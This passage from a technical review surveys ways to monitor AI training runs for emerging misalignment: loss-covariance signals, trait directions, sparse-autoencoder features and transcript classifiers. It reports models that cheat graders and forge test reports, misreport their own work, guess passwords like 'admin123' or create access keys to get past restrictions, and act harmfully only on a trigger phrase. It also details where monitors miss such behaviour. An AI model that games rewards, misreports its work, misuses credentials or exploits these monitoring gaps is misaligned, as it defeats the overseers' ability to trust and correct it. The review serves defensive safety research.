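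Most of the stages matched changes that the researchers could identify by other means. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer phrases. In the third and fourth stages, it formed an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. Runs with other random seeds went through similar stages. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) likewise found stable estimates at the end of ten training runs of a similar model.

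*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) shows that development hidden in the training loss can be visible as plateaus in the coefficient. The choice of data affects what can be seen in the coefficient, and measuring it on code made the formation of the induction circuit easier to see.

The coefficient has drawbacks as a live alarm. Researchers have mostly matched its changes to known events after training, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition before it happened. Estimating it also takes a lot of compute. If each estimate took 1,000 sampling steps, and each of those used as much compute as a training step, measuring every 50 training steps would take 20 times the compute of the run itself. A developer could more realistically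 estimate it at a few checkpoints. The theory also assumes a loss of the kind used in pretraining, so in reinforcement learning the developer would have to measure the coefficient on a fixed body of text.

### Losses that begin to move together

*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) proposes a signal that takes much less compute to measure. A new ability changes a model's predictions on many examples at once, so the losses on those examples should start to fluctuate together. This can happen while the average loss is still flat, because training has begun to move the weights back and forth along a useful direction but has not yet moved them far along it.

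The method starts with a probe set of $m$ examples. At regular intervals, the developer records the model's loss on each one and keeps the latest $W$ readings in a sliding window. The covariance between examples $i$ and $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t}\bigl(\ell_i(t)-\bar\ell_i\bigr)\bigl(\ell_j(t)-\bar\ell_j\bigr).$$

The eigenvalues $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_m$ of this matrix show how much of the fluctuation is shared. Their variance, which Hennick and Corlouer call the spectral heat capacity, is the warning signal. A second number, the participation ratio, estimates how many independent patterns of fluctuation are present:

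$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_k \nu_k\bigr)^2}{\sum_k \nu_k^2}.$$

Suppose the losses on four examples each have a variance of 1. If the losses fluctuate independently, all four eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 1, so the variance of the eigenvalues is zero and the participation ratio is 4. If every pair of losses has a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so their variance is 2.43 and the participation ratio is 1.2.

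In some physical systems, the force that restores equilibrium weakens as a transition approaches. If that force is $-kx$ at a displacement $x$, the variance caused by random disturbances and the recovery time are both proportional to $1/k$. When $k$ falls to a quarter of its value, both quadruple, so an engineer can see the fluctuations grow before the system changes state.

Other transitions have no such precursor. The system has two stable states and jumps from one to the other, although neither has become less stable. Nothing flattens beforehand, so the fluctuations do not grow. Hennick and Corlouer argue that in some jumps of this kind the losses start moving together once training has found the new direction, but this detects a transition only after it has started. A harmful change could be of either kind, so the absence of growing fluctuations does not rule one out.

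The eigenvalue variance can also rise without any transition. If every loss in the probe set falls steadily, as in ordinary learning, the losses move together and one eigenvalue dominates. If a higher learning rate doubles the size of every fluctuation, the eigenvalue variance becomes 16 times as large, though the participation ratio stays the same. A new ability also goes undetected if it affects none of the examples in the probe set.

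### How much warning these signals give

Hennick and Corlouer tested their signal on simple linear networks, the formation of induction circuits, emergent misalignment, and grokking, in which a model fits its training examples long before it suddenly starts to solve new ones. They report that it worked in all four. But they already knew when each transition happened, and Howe (2026) notes in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that they give no lead time, calibration or false-alarm rate.

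Howe's experience shows why those figures matter. One of his spectral signals, which needed no knowledge of the ability being learned, at first gave 34,200 steps of warning of grokking. But in a confirmation test with criteria fixed in advance, it raised false alarms in runs where grokking could not happen. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training method. Success on known transitions is therefore not enough to show that a signal works, though this failure does not refute Hennick and Corlouer, who used a different signal, the loss covariance.

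Similar methods track recent weight updates instead of losses. In *The Spectral Edge Thesis*, Xu (2026) found changes in the eigenvalues before grokking in all 24 runs that used weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, and in none of 24 runs without it. Results can depend heavily on the length of the window. In *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026), a detector with a window of 5 or 10 readings fired in all three control runs, where no grokking occurred. With a window of 20 or 30, it fired in none of the control runs and detected grokking in all three other runs.

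A window of 20 readings would cover 1,000 steps of the example run, so a 100-step transition would span only two or three readings. To track it, the developer would have to record the probe losses more often than the other signals. Measuring the loss on 200 short probe examples every five steps would take 800,000 single-example passes during the run. That much computation is practical for most large runs, but no longer negligible.

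The best-tested warning signal is specific to one ability. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds and measured when each formed an induction circuit. The circuit depends on an attention head that attends to the previous token, and this head develops first. An alarm on that head came a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of training, before the ability appeared. The best possible threshold on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

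Even this alarm was not reliable everywhere. Howe designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, then trained ten models that could not form the circuit, and the alarm went off in all ten. Requiring early signs of the behaviour at the same reading removed every false alarm. Halving the learning rate also more than doubled the gap between the appearance of the head and that of the ability, so a forecast that assumed a fixed number of steps would have been wrong. These were two-layer models learning one well-understood ability, and researchers know of no comparable precursor for deception.

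### What a change in these signals justifies

An alarm from any of these signals justifies examining the model, but not stopping the run automatically. Verma used a rule that stopped runs when output entropy fell too low. It ended one mixture-of-experts run at around step 50, just after validation accuracy had risen from 50.8% to 58.6%. When Verma resumed the run, accuracy reached 65.3% by step 70. Entropy had fallen because the model was assigning more probability to good answers. Verma now recommends using validation results to decide when to stop a run, once the training method has proved stable.

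If the KL divergence on neutral prompts jumps, the developer can save a checkpoint and first examine the prompts where the model's answers changed most. Behavioural tests are still needed when the signals show nothing unusual, because training loss alone missed nearly half the dangerous checkpoints in the experiment by Nghiem and colleagues.

Change signals also help developers interpret a signal with a known meaning. Suppose the mean activation along a direction associated with deception rises sharply. If the gradient norm, KL divergence and geometric drift all jumped at the same step, the developer should first check for a change in the data, the learning rate or the software. If they stayed level, the rise is more specific to that direction and deserves more suspicion.

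The developer can measure this by comparing the movement along the direction with the total drift. If the mean activation has moved 10 units in total and 1 unit along the deception direction, that direction accounts for 1% of the squared drift. This is 41 times the average for a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, which is about 0.024%. But activations do not drift equally in all directions, so even harmless training could produce a share that large. The developer needs the same measurement from healthy runs before treating 1% as unusual.

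## Signals that show what has changed

When KL divergence jumps, a developer wants to know whether the model has become less honest or has only learned a new way to format its answers. One method is to choose a trait in advance, find a direction in activation space that represents it, and measure how far the model's activations move along that direction. Another is to split the activations into thousands or millions of components, without choosing any beforehand, and see which have grown.

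### From a trait to a number

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed only four of 217 dangerous checkpoints. It tracked seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that express the trait and five that express its opposite. For example, a prompt for harmlessness tells the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and an opposing one tells it to help regardless.

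They combined every system prompt with the same 30 questions, such as whether it is ever okay to lie. For each combination they recorded the activation at the last token of the input, just before the model begins its answer. This gives 150 activations for the trait and 150 for its opposite. The trait direction is the difference between the two means, scaled to length 1:

$$d = \frac{\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}\rVert}.$$

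Because both sides use the same questions, the subject matter largely cancels out, leaving the effect of the instructions.

Every layer has its own version of each direction, so the researchers had to pick a layer. They added candidate directions to the activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering, and chose a layer where this strongly changed the answers without making them incoherent.

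To measure a checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts through it, averaged the activations at the chosen layer, and projected the average onto each direction. For checkpoint $k$ and trait $t$,

$$s_t^{(k)} = \bar h^{(k)}\cdot d_t, \qquad \Delta s_t^{(k)} = s_t^{(k)} - s_t^{(0)}.$$

The seven values of $\Delta s$ form the checkpoint's profile. The researchers divided each value by the length of the starting model's mean activation, because that length varies about 80-fold between models. They extracted the directions once, before fine-tuning, and kept them fixed.

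Projecting activations onto a trait direction measures only the part of a change that lies along that direction. Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the direction for honesty was (0.6, 0.8). If the mean activation moves from (2, 2) to (1, 1), the projection falls from 2.8 to 1.4. If it moves from (2, 2) to (6, −1), the projection stays at 2.8, although the mean has moved 5 units.

### Persona vectors

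The method builds on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is also a difference between two mean activations, but these come only from the tokens of model answers that clearly show the trait or its opposite. Chen and colleagues used the vectors to monitor fine-tuning and predict how it would shift a model's character. Models that moved further along a trait's vector during fine-tuning tended to show more of that trait afterwards.

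A fixed direction is useful only if it keeps its meaning while the model changes. There is some evidence that it can. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions from early checkpoints of an Olmo 3 model and used them to steer the model after preference tuning. A sycophancy direction extracted 210 billion tokens into pretraining changed the later model's answers. The "evil" direction took longer to form, and most of its effects were not statistically significant when it was extracted before about 2.9 trillion tokens.

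*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure for obtaining a direction failed for some traits, though a direction copied from a related fine-tuned model could work instead. The paper does not establish whether its map of traits still holds after fine-tuning.

### The seven-trait monitor on new datasets

Nghiem and colleagues fitted a predictor for each of their four models to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from a checkpoint's seven-number profile, since the profile alone does not show whether the checkpoint is dangerous. Each predictor flagged a checkpoint when the expected rate exceeded 6%.

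The predictors were fitted on 48 fine-tuning runs that used four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture that included some answers to harmful requests, and school mathematics. They were tested on 36 runs that used three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. Each run used LoRA on 1,000 examples and produced 13 checkpoints. The test runs therefore produced 468 checkpoints, 217 dangerous and 251 safe.

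The table compares the seven traits with other signals. The last column gives the chance that a dangerous checkpoint scores higher than a safe one, a measure that does not depend on the threshold.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 4 (1.8%) | 5 (2.0%) | 98.9% |
| "Evil" persona vector | 8 (3.7%) | 64 (25.5%) | 93.9% |
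| Size of the weight change, by layer | 37 (17.1%) | 27 (10.8%) | 93.7% |
| Seven principal components of the drift | 39 (18.0%) | 5 (2.0%) | 95.7% |
| Dominant axis of the seven traits | 41 (18.9%) | 12 (4.8%) | 93.9% |
| Total size of the drift | 52 (24.0%) | 5 (2.0%) | 95.9% |
| 256 dictionary features | 69 (31.8%) | 50 (19.9%) | 87.3% |
| Training loss | 102 (47.0%) | 40 (15.9%) | 76.3% |

The researchers also tested the monitor with other directions in place of the seven traits. It missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints with seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% with seven random directions, so the choice of traits matters.

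The signals differ much less in how well they rank checkpoints than in how many dangerous ones they miss. Total drift ranks checkpoints correctly 95.9% of the time but misses a quarter of the dangerous ones, partly because a threshold fitted on some datasets is too high for others.

The false-alarm rate of 2.0% also depends on the type of predictor. It comes from a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, flagged 29 safe checkpoints, and a simple weighted sum flagged 53. The three predictors were almost equally accurate on the calibration data alone (70.5% to 71.7%), so a developer could not have known from those figures that the random forest would raise so few false alarms.

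The labels are noisy too. At each checkpoint the model answered 72 questions once each. When all 72 answers can be scored, a checkpoint is labeled dangerous if at least five are misaligned, so one answer can change the label. However, the labels do not depend much on the grader. A second grading model agreed on the final checkpoint of all 36 runs. The monitor's predictions also closely followed the results of a separate safety test of 140 prompts.

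### How much warning it gave

The monitor rarely gave advance warning. It first fired before the model crossed the 6% threshold in four of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, at the same checkpoint as the crossing in 16, and after the crossing in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps. The longest average lead was 10 steps, or one checkpoint, for LLaMA on risky financial advice.

All five of the monitor's false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, and it never fired in the 12 runs that stayed safe. This makes it more useful for deciding when to run behavioural tests than for forecasting their results. The behavioural test needs 72 written answers, each graded twice by GPT-4o, so running it at all 400 measurements of the example run would take 28,800 answers and 57,600 gradings. The monitor would need 46,000 passes over short prompts, with no answers to write or grade.

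### Why one axis is not enough

Fine-tuning moved the models mostly in one direction within the space of the seven traits. In a PCA of the profiles from the ends of the 48 calibration runs, one axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance. Movement along this axis mainly means lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking. The axis hardly changed when the researchers left out any one dataset, so it does not depend on a single kind of harmful data.

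Harmless training can move a model along the same axis as harmful training. In LLaMA and Gemma, training on school mathematics produced drift in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, and only the distance differed. Distance also does not always indicate how misaligned a model has become. Two LLaMA runs moved almost equally far along the axis, but 4.0% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 29.2% after training on subtle misinformation.

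The full profile can separate such cases because it records the change in each trait, whereas the axis combines them into one number. Suppose the axis is the sum of harmlessness and honesty. A model that falls by 4 in harmlessness alone and a model that falls by 2 in both traits show the same change along the axis, −4, but have different profiles.

Which traits are monitored matters more than how many. Monitoring honesty alone missed six dangerous checkpoints, and monitoring honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility led to the same decisions as monitoring all seven traits. But monitoring harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking missed 63, including every dangerous LLaMA checkpoint, even though this set had the best worst-case result across models of any three traits on the calibration data. The most useful traits also differed greatly between models, so monitoring all seven is a reasonable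 precaution.

A fall along the honesty direction is a reason to test the model's honesty, but it does not establish that the model lies more. Nghiem and colleagues describe their traits as a joint coordinate system, not as separate measures of seven dispositions. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of one model, each fine-tuned towards a different trait, and found that a shared axis made up about half the length of every shift. Once that axis was removed, traits that were opposites in behaviour were no more opposed in activation space than random pairs.

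### Matched harmless and harmful fine-tuning

A monitor might react to any fine-tuning on advice or stories, whether harmful or not. To test this, Nghiem and colleagues took 1,000 prompts at a time from a dataset about extreme sports whose original answers endorse reckless behaviour. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. The researchers then trained each of the four models separately on the reckless answers and on the safe ones, with three random seeds for each.

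Reckless answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model, while safe answers led to rates of at most 0.5%. Across all 312 checkpoints, the existing monitor missed six of the 96 dangerous ones and flagged two of the 216 safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints. The six checkpoints it missed had misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%, close to the threshold.

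Training on safe answers produced 72% as much drift as training on reckless ones in LLaMA, and 65% as much in Qwen. The monitor's predicted misalignment was only 21% and 39% of the level for reckless answers, because the profiles differed in shape as well as size. The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of harmfulness, since GPT-4o wrote the safe answers but not the reckless ones, and the two sets may also have differed in style.

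The results also support using reference runs. LLaMA's seven-trait drift averaged 0.40 to 0.43 of the starting activation's length after harmless training, and 0.56 to 0.57 after harmful training (95% intervals). A developer who already had the harmless runs could have identified the harmful ones by the size of the drift alone. Without them, a harmless drift of 0.41 would look large and suspicious.

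### Where the calibration broke down

The monitor needs examples of dangerous training in its calibration data. In one test, the researchers removed all three harmful-advice datasets from that data, and the monitor still missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when tested on them. When they also removed the extreme-sports runs, it missed 68.0%, including every dangerous checkpoint in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma.

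The remaining calibration data explain much of this failure. They contained three dangerous checkpoints for LLaMA and none for Qwen or Gemma. A random forest averages values from its calibration data, so it cannot predict a rate above the highest one in those data. If none of those values exceeds 6%, its alarm cannot go off.

The monitor failed in a different way when the training method changed. LoRA trains small added matrices, while full fine-tuning updates all the weights. On 36 fully fine-tuned runs, the monitor calibrated on LoRA runs raised no false alarms but missed 83 of 382 dangerous checkpoints (21.7%). It still ranked checkpoints well, at 93%, so the threshold was the main problem. Lowering the threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but the researchers chose that value using the knowledge of which checkpoints were dangerous.

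Movement along the dominant axis was also slower under LoRA, where it built up over about 60 steps, than under full fine-tuning, where it levelled off within 10. A developer who measured every 50 steps would see the whole change under full fine-tuning as one jump.

Results on larger models were inconsistent. A random forest monitor calibrated on the four smaller models caught every dangerous checkpoint in Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, and flagged 7.4% of safe ones. In the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints. A monitor that used a weighted sum instead of the random forest missed 34.5% of them. After the researchers refitted the random forest on calibration runs from that Qwen model, it missed nine of the 55 and raised no false alarms.

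Longer training caused false alarms. Over 626 steps of training on harmless general instructions, an alarm based only on the dominant axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints. A new version that also used the step number and the average movement per step had no misses in long harmful runs and flagged at most 2.8% of harmless checkpoints in any model. Adding the step number to the seven traits worked less well, and one such version flagged 95% of harmless LLaMA checkpoints. The 626 steps are only about 3% of the length of the example run.

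The monitors failed worst on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. The original monitor never fired at any threshold, probably because it measures movement from the start of the run and these models had little further to move. After recalibration, the new monitor flagged every checkpoint, safe or dangerous, at any threshold from 5% to 15%. Fine-tuning could start from a misaligned model in practice, since document training alone raised misalignment in two of Golechha and colleagues' models. This is another reason to keep a fixed reference from an earlier checkpoint.

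When GPT-4.1 reworded the system prompts without changing their intent, the share of missed checkpoints rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, although ranking hardly changed. The developer should therefore keep both the prompts and the directions fixed, or recalibrate after changing the prompts.

Neutral prompts could easily miss deliberately hidden behaviour, which Nghiem and colleagues did not test. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on 500 harmful answers to prompts that began with a trigger phrase and 500 harmless answers to the same prompts without it. The models showed the harmful trait strongly with the trigger and stayed near their normal level without it.

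### Trait directions in reinforcement learning

The seven-trait experiments all used supervised fine-tuning, so their error rates may not apply to the example run. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked fixed directions during reinforcement learning. They trained open models on programming tasks whose grader had the same three loopholes that Golechha and colleagues used.

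Their directions represent three abilities that a model needs in order to cheat knowingly: judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether the grader will accept it, and finding a way to exploit the difference. At every checkpoint, they gave the model the same set of finished programs to assess and projected its activations onto these directions. Using fixed programs matters because a signal measured on the model's own programs would also change as those programs changed.

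In the main model, which has 14 billion weights, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12% as cheating became dominant. The three abilities appeared in order before cheating became frequent. Removing the three directions from the activations reduced cheating and largely preserved the model's ability to program.

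However, the researchers forecast later cheating by asking the model about each program and having two other models score its replies. Scores from checkpoints where cheating was still rare predicted later cheating. There is no comparable forecast from the activation projections, which an internal monitor would record.

Models can also report on themselves more directly. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found that GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful after harmful fine-tuning and less harmful after corrective training. Such ratings are easy to collect, but a model that had learned to deceive could give false ones.

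Reinforcement learning can also weaken a fixed detector. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained models not to read a forbidden file. The original probe became less reliable at some checkpoints, but a refitted probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint because the models still represented the information, but in a different direction.

### Features found without naming them first

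With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers don't have to choose traits in advance. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of these features have a recognisable meaning. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" ranked GPT-4o's internal features by how much their average activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, then tested whether steering the model with each of the top 1,000 changed its behaviour. Ten stood out. The strongest, called the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned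 models. Several of the others represent sarcasm.

The toxic persona feature perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones, but the researchers had selected it using many of the same misaligned models, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be on new models. Better evidence for the feature is that it also became more active in the reward-hacking model described earlier, even though that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

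Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions. The feature rose substantially when only 5% of the data was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. Each proportion was tested in a separate fine-tuning run and measured after the run had finished. The result therefore shows that the feature responds to a smaller proportion of incorrect data than the behavioural test does, but it does not show that the feature rises earlier within a single run.

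Wang and colleagues tested whether the method could find an unanticipated problem by ranking the features again using only the fine-tuning data. Of 2.1 million features, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, which is few enough for a person to inspect. But confirming by steering that these features mattered required a test for the misbehaviour, which the researchers already had. They also note that their fine-tuning was brief and the misbehaviour prominent, which made the relevant features easier to find.

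A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features for two models, so an engineer can look for features that only one of them uses. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found two such features in models with emergent misalignment, without a list of traits to look for. Strengthening one of these features increased misalignment in all three tasks the researchers examined.

### Following a fixed dictionary through reinforcement learning

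If an engineer trains a new SAE at each checkpoint, feature 500 at one step has nothing to do with feature 500 at the next. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, solved this by pooling activations from every checkpoint and training one SAE on them all. They then froze it and recorded $m_f(t)$, the average strength of feature $f$ at checkpoint $t$. The drift of a feature between the start of the run and its last checkpoint, $T$, is

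$$\Delta_f = m_f(T) - m_f(0).$$

A positive value means that training strengthened the feature.

The study's main run trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics for 600 steps and saved 13 checkpoints, 50 steps apart, the same interval as in the example run. The dictionary had 12,288 features, and most of the change was in about ten of them. The largest drift was nearly five times as great in a layer near the output as in an early one. The features that grew mostly represent formatting, such as paragraph breaks, mathematical symbols and the start of a new step, while features for the content of a problem tended to shrink.

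A rise in formatting features is normal in healthy reinforcement learning, so an alarm on it would waste people's time. About 86% of the growth came in the first 50 steps, so a reference taken from later in the run would make the start look highly abnormal.

The method is less suitable for live monitoring. The dictionary used activations from the final checkpoint, which a developer does not have while the run is under way. It also missed slightly more than half the variance in the activations, so a change could occur in the part it missed. Du and colleagues did not look for misalignment, but the model in one of their runs learned to exploit its reward. Its answers to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to nine, giving only the result, while the reward stayed high. Its answers to other problems stayed at normal length, and the features for arithmetic reasoning remained stable. A monitor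 that followed those features on separate prompts would have missed the change.

### Combining named and unnamed signals

A set of trait directions can miss any change that nobody thought to name. Dictionary features cover far more, but giving each one its own control chart would produce too many false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.27% per chart, 12,288 features would produce about 33 false alarms at every measurement, and 2.1 million features would produce about 5,700.

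Widening the limits to about 5.2 standard deviations would bring the 12,288 charts combined back to roughly one false signal in 370 measurements if the features were normally distributed. But dictionary features are zero most of the time and occasionally large, so their averages may have much longer tails than a normal distribution. The developer would therefore have to set the limits from healthy runs.

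In the one direct comparison, by Nghiem and colleagues, the seven named traits clearly outperformed dictionary features, but the test put the features at a disadvantage. The dictionary had only 256 features, and the researchers trained it in seconds on a small sample from the model before fine-tuning. They then had only 156 checkpoints per model to learn how to interpret the 256 feature values. Even so, with gradient boosting the features ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones 97.5% of the time, close to the 98.9% for the seven traits, although the fixed threshold still missed 41.9% of dangerous checkpoints. The result supports using named traits when calibration data are scarce, but it is little evidence of how a dictionary of millions of features would perform.

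The developer of the example run could combine several kinds of signal. One proposal is to use trait directions, measured every 50 steps, for five of the 12 signals, and the size of the drift outside those five directions for a sixth, which would serve the same purpose as SPE in a plant. Every 2,000 steps, or after an unexplained alarm, someone could compare dictionary features with those of an earlier checkpoint and read the few dozen that had changed most. If steering or behavioural tests confirmed that one of them mattered, the developer could add it to the regular signals. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature could be added now. Each added feature would still need chart limits from healthy runs, and if it was discovered halfway through a run, the developer would need to have kept earlier checkpoints on which to measure it.

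## Monitoring training episodes as well as checkpoints

Most of the signals described so far are averages over a fixed set of prompts, computed once per checkpoint. They can show a general shift in a model, such as a fall along its honesty direction. Reinforcement learning also produces a transcript of each episode, in which the model attempts one task. The transcript contains everything the model wrote, every tool it used and every result the tools returned, so it can show a rare act, such as a forged test report, that hardly changes any average.

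Suppose each step of the example run trains on 1,024 episodes, so there are 51,200 episodes between measurements. If the model forges a test report in one episode in 10,000, about five of these episodes contain a forgery. If a signal for deception is ten standard deviations above normal in each of those five, they raise the average over all 51,200 by 0.001 standard deviations, while chance alone moves it by about 0.004. A chart of the average could not show the forgeries, though each of the five episodes stands out on its own.

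The developer has to examine about 30,000 randomly sampled episodes to have a 95% chance of finding even one forged test report. Rates from episodes are also harder to compare over time, because the tasks change during the run and newer tasks may offer more chances to cheat. Fixed prompts avoid that problem but may never give the model a chance to forge a test report, so the developer needs both kinds of measurement.

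### Screening transcripts by their activations

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes how the company screened transcripts from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. The researchers began with a list of concepts that included reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, distress and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it). An automated system built sets of contrasting examples for these concepts, and the researchers used the examples to find the matching SAE features.

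They then periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. If that value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set, they flagged the transcript. A system based on Claude grouped and filtered the flagged transcripts, and people read the most concerning ones.

Using the highest activation, like recording the largest KL divergence on any prompt, keeps a brief spike from being averaged away. But a longer transcript is more likely to contain a high value by chance. If one token in 100,000 exceeds the limit by chance, about 1% of 1,000-token transcripts and 39% of 50,000-token transcripts will contain at least one such token. Episodes often grow longer during reinforcement learning, so the developer should compare each transcript with reference transcripts of similar length.

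A limit at the 99th percentile also flags many harmless transcripts. In the example run, each feature would flag about 512 of every 51,200 transcripts even if nothing had changed. People could not read them all, so the automated filter largely determines which ones they read.

The screen found several kinds of unwanted behaviour. Distress features pointed to transcripts where the model kept switching between answers, or committed to one and then abandoned it. Features for cheating and evaluation awareness pointed to transcripts where the model wrote code to suit a narrow test case, or chose an answer based on what a grader would want. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that the screen exposed, but never used the feature activations as a training signal. Anthropic gives no estimate of how many bad episodes the screen missed.

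The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, from transcripts with concerning behaviour to the activations behind it. Most notably, the activations suggested that the model was sometimes knowingly dishonest. In one case, the model described an image that was not there. Its written reasoning never mentioned that the image was missing, but a feature for missing attachments was active. In another, the model dropped a correct claim when the user objected, and a feature labelled "not legitimate" became active.

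### Classifiers that read what the model did

Some monitors need only the transcript's text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with the same weights, reports results from three classifiers. The first looks for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, and assesses whether they earned reward. The second looks for final reports that contradict what the model did. The third looks for passwords and other credentials that the model should not have used or searched for.

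| Share of episodes flagged | Mythos 5.1 | Earlier Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned reward | 0.06% | 0.12% to 0.44% |
| Attempts to cheat | about 20% | up to 28% |
| False report of its own work | 0.18% | 0.16% to 0.59% |
| Credential misuse, older environments | none | below 0.01% |
| Credential misuse, all environments | 0.43% | no comparison |

Attempts to cheat were hundreds of times as common as cheating that earned reward, so an alarm on every attempt would go off constantly. Rewarded cheating is a better basis for an alarm because training reinforces whatever earns reward. Anthropic sampled episodes for this classifier at every training step, and the rate stayed roughly level throughout.

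The rate of credential misuse depended heavily on the tasks. The model never misused credentials in the environments that Anthropic had also used for much earlier models. Across the full mix, which included newer environments, the classifier flagged 0.43% of episodes, or about 220 in every 51,200. A developer who monitored only the older environments to keep the comparison fair would have seen no credential misuse.

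### Simulated computers that rewarded password guessing

Part of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning took place on simulated computers that the model operated through a graphical interface. Relatively early in the run, people reading transcripts noticed that some of these environments favoured episodes with destructive actions. In a small fraction of the training mix, tasks opened on a login screen, but the prompts gave no suitable username or password. This encouraged the model to guess common combinations, such as "admin" and "admin123". In more extreme cases, it created new access keys to get past the screen.

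Anthropic then built an evaluation from simulated computers that had not shown this problem in training. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess login details in every attempt, and in about 20% of attempts it did something more serious to get around the environment's restrictions. Other production Claude models also guessed every time, so the behaviour is widespread, but the evaluation does not show how much this training run added to it.

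The discovery led to a wider audit, which found that training also encouraged other shortcuts, such as searching for files that contained the answers and tampering with the simulated computer. On new tasks built to test for these shortcuts, Mythos 5.1 cheated about 15% of the time. Anthropic examined every computer-use environment and found that about half either rewarded hacking or contained an accessible way to do it. It temporarily withdrew those environments from future runs and added new ones to discourage the behaviour.

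Anthropic had tested the environments for such loopholes before training, but the older models it used could not find some of them. It also had not retested old environments after improving its checks. It has since found that a weaker model can discover more of the loopholes if given much more computing time and suitable instructions.

An automated monitor might not have done better than the people reading transcripts. A model can reach the same result in many ways on a simulated computer. For example, if the developer blocks the command line, the model may run code through the web browser instead. Anthropic reports that its classifiers often failed to distinguish hacks from other unusual actions.

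### Counting flags in each environment

The developer could make problems like this easier to find by counting flagged episodes separately for each environment. Suppose the 51,200 episodes in each interval of the example run come from 256 environments with 200 episodes each, and a classifier normally flags 1% of them. The total number flagged is then about 512, with a standard deviation of about 23. If one environment starts rewarding password guessing and its flagged share rises to 10%, the total grows by only about 18, which is well within ordinary variation, but the count for that environment rises from about 2 to about 20.

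An alarm at 11 or more flags in any environment would detect this and give about one false alarm in the whole run, if the episodes were independent. The model usually attempts the same prompt several times, so the episodes are not independent, and the developer would have to adjust the limit using healthy runs. This scheme is a proposal, and it still depends on a classifier that recognises the behaviour.

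### Turning activations into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no list of concepts, because it translates an activation into ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made NLAs from two copies of the model under study. One copy, $V$, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it in fewer than 500 tokens. The other, $R$, reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the average error,

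$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2.$$

After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The descriptions omit the rest, much as a few principal components omit the variation that SPE measures.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and many contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that doesn't appear in it. General themes are right more often than specific details, and a claim is more reliable if it recurs across several tokens.

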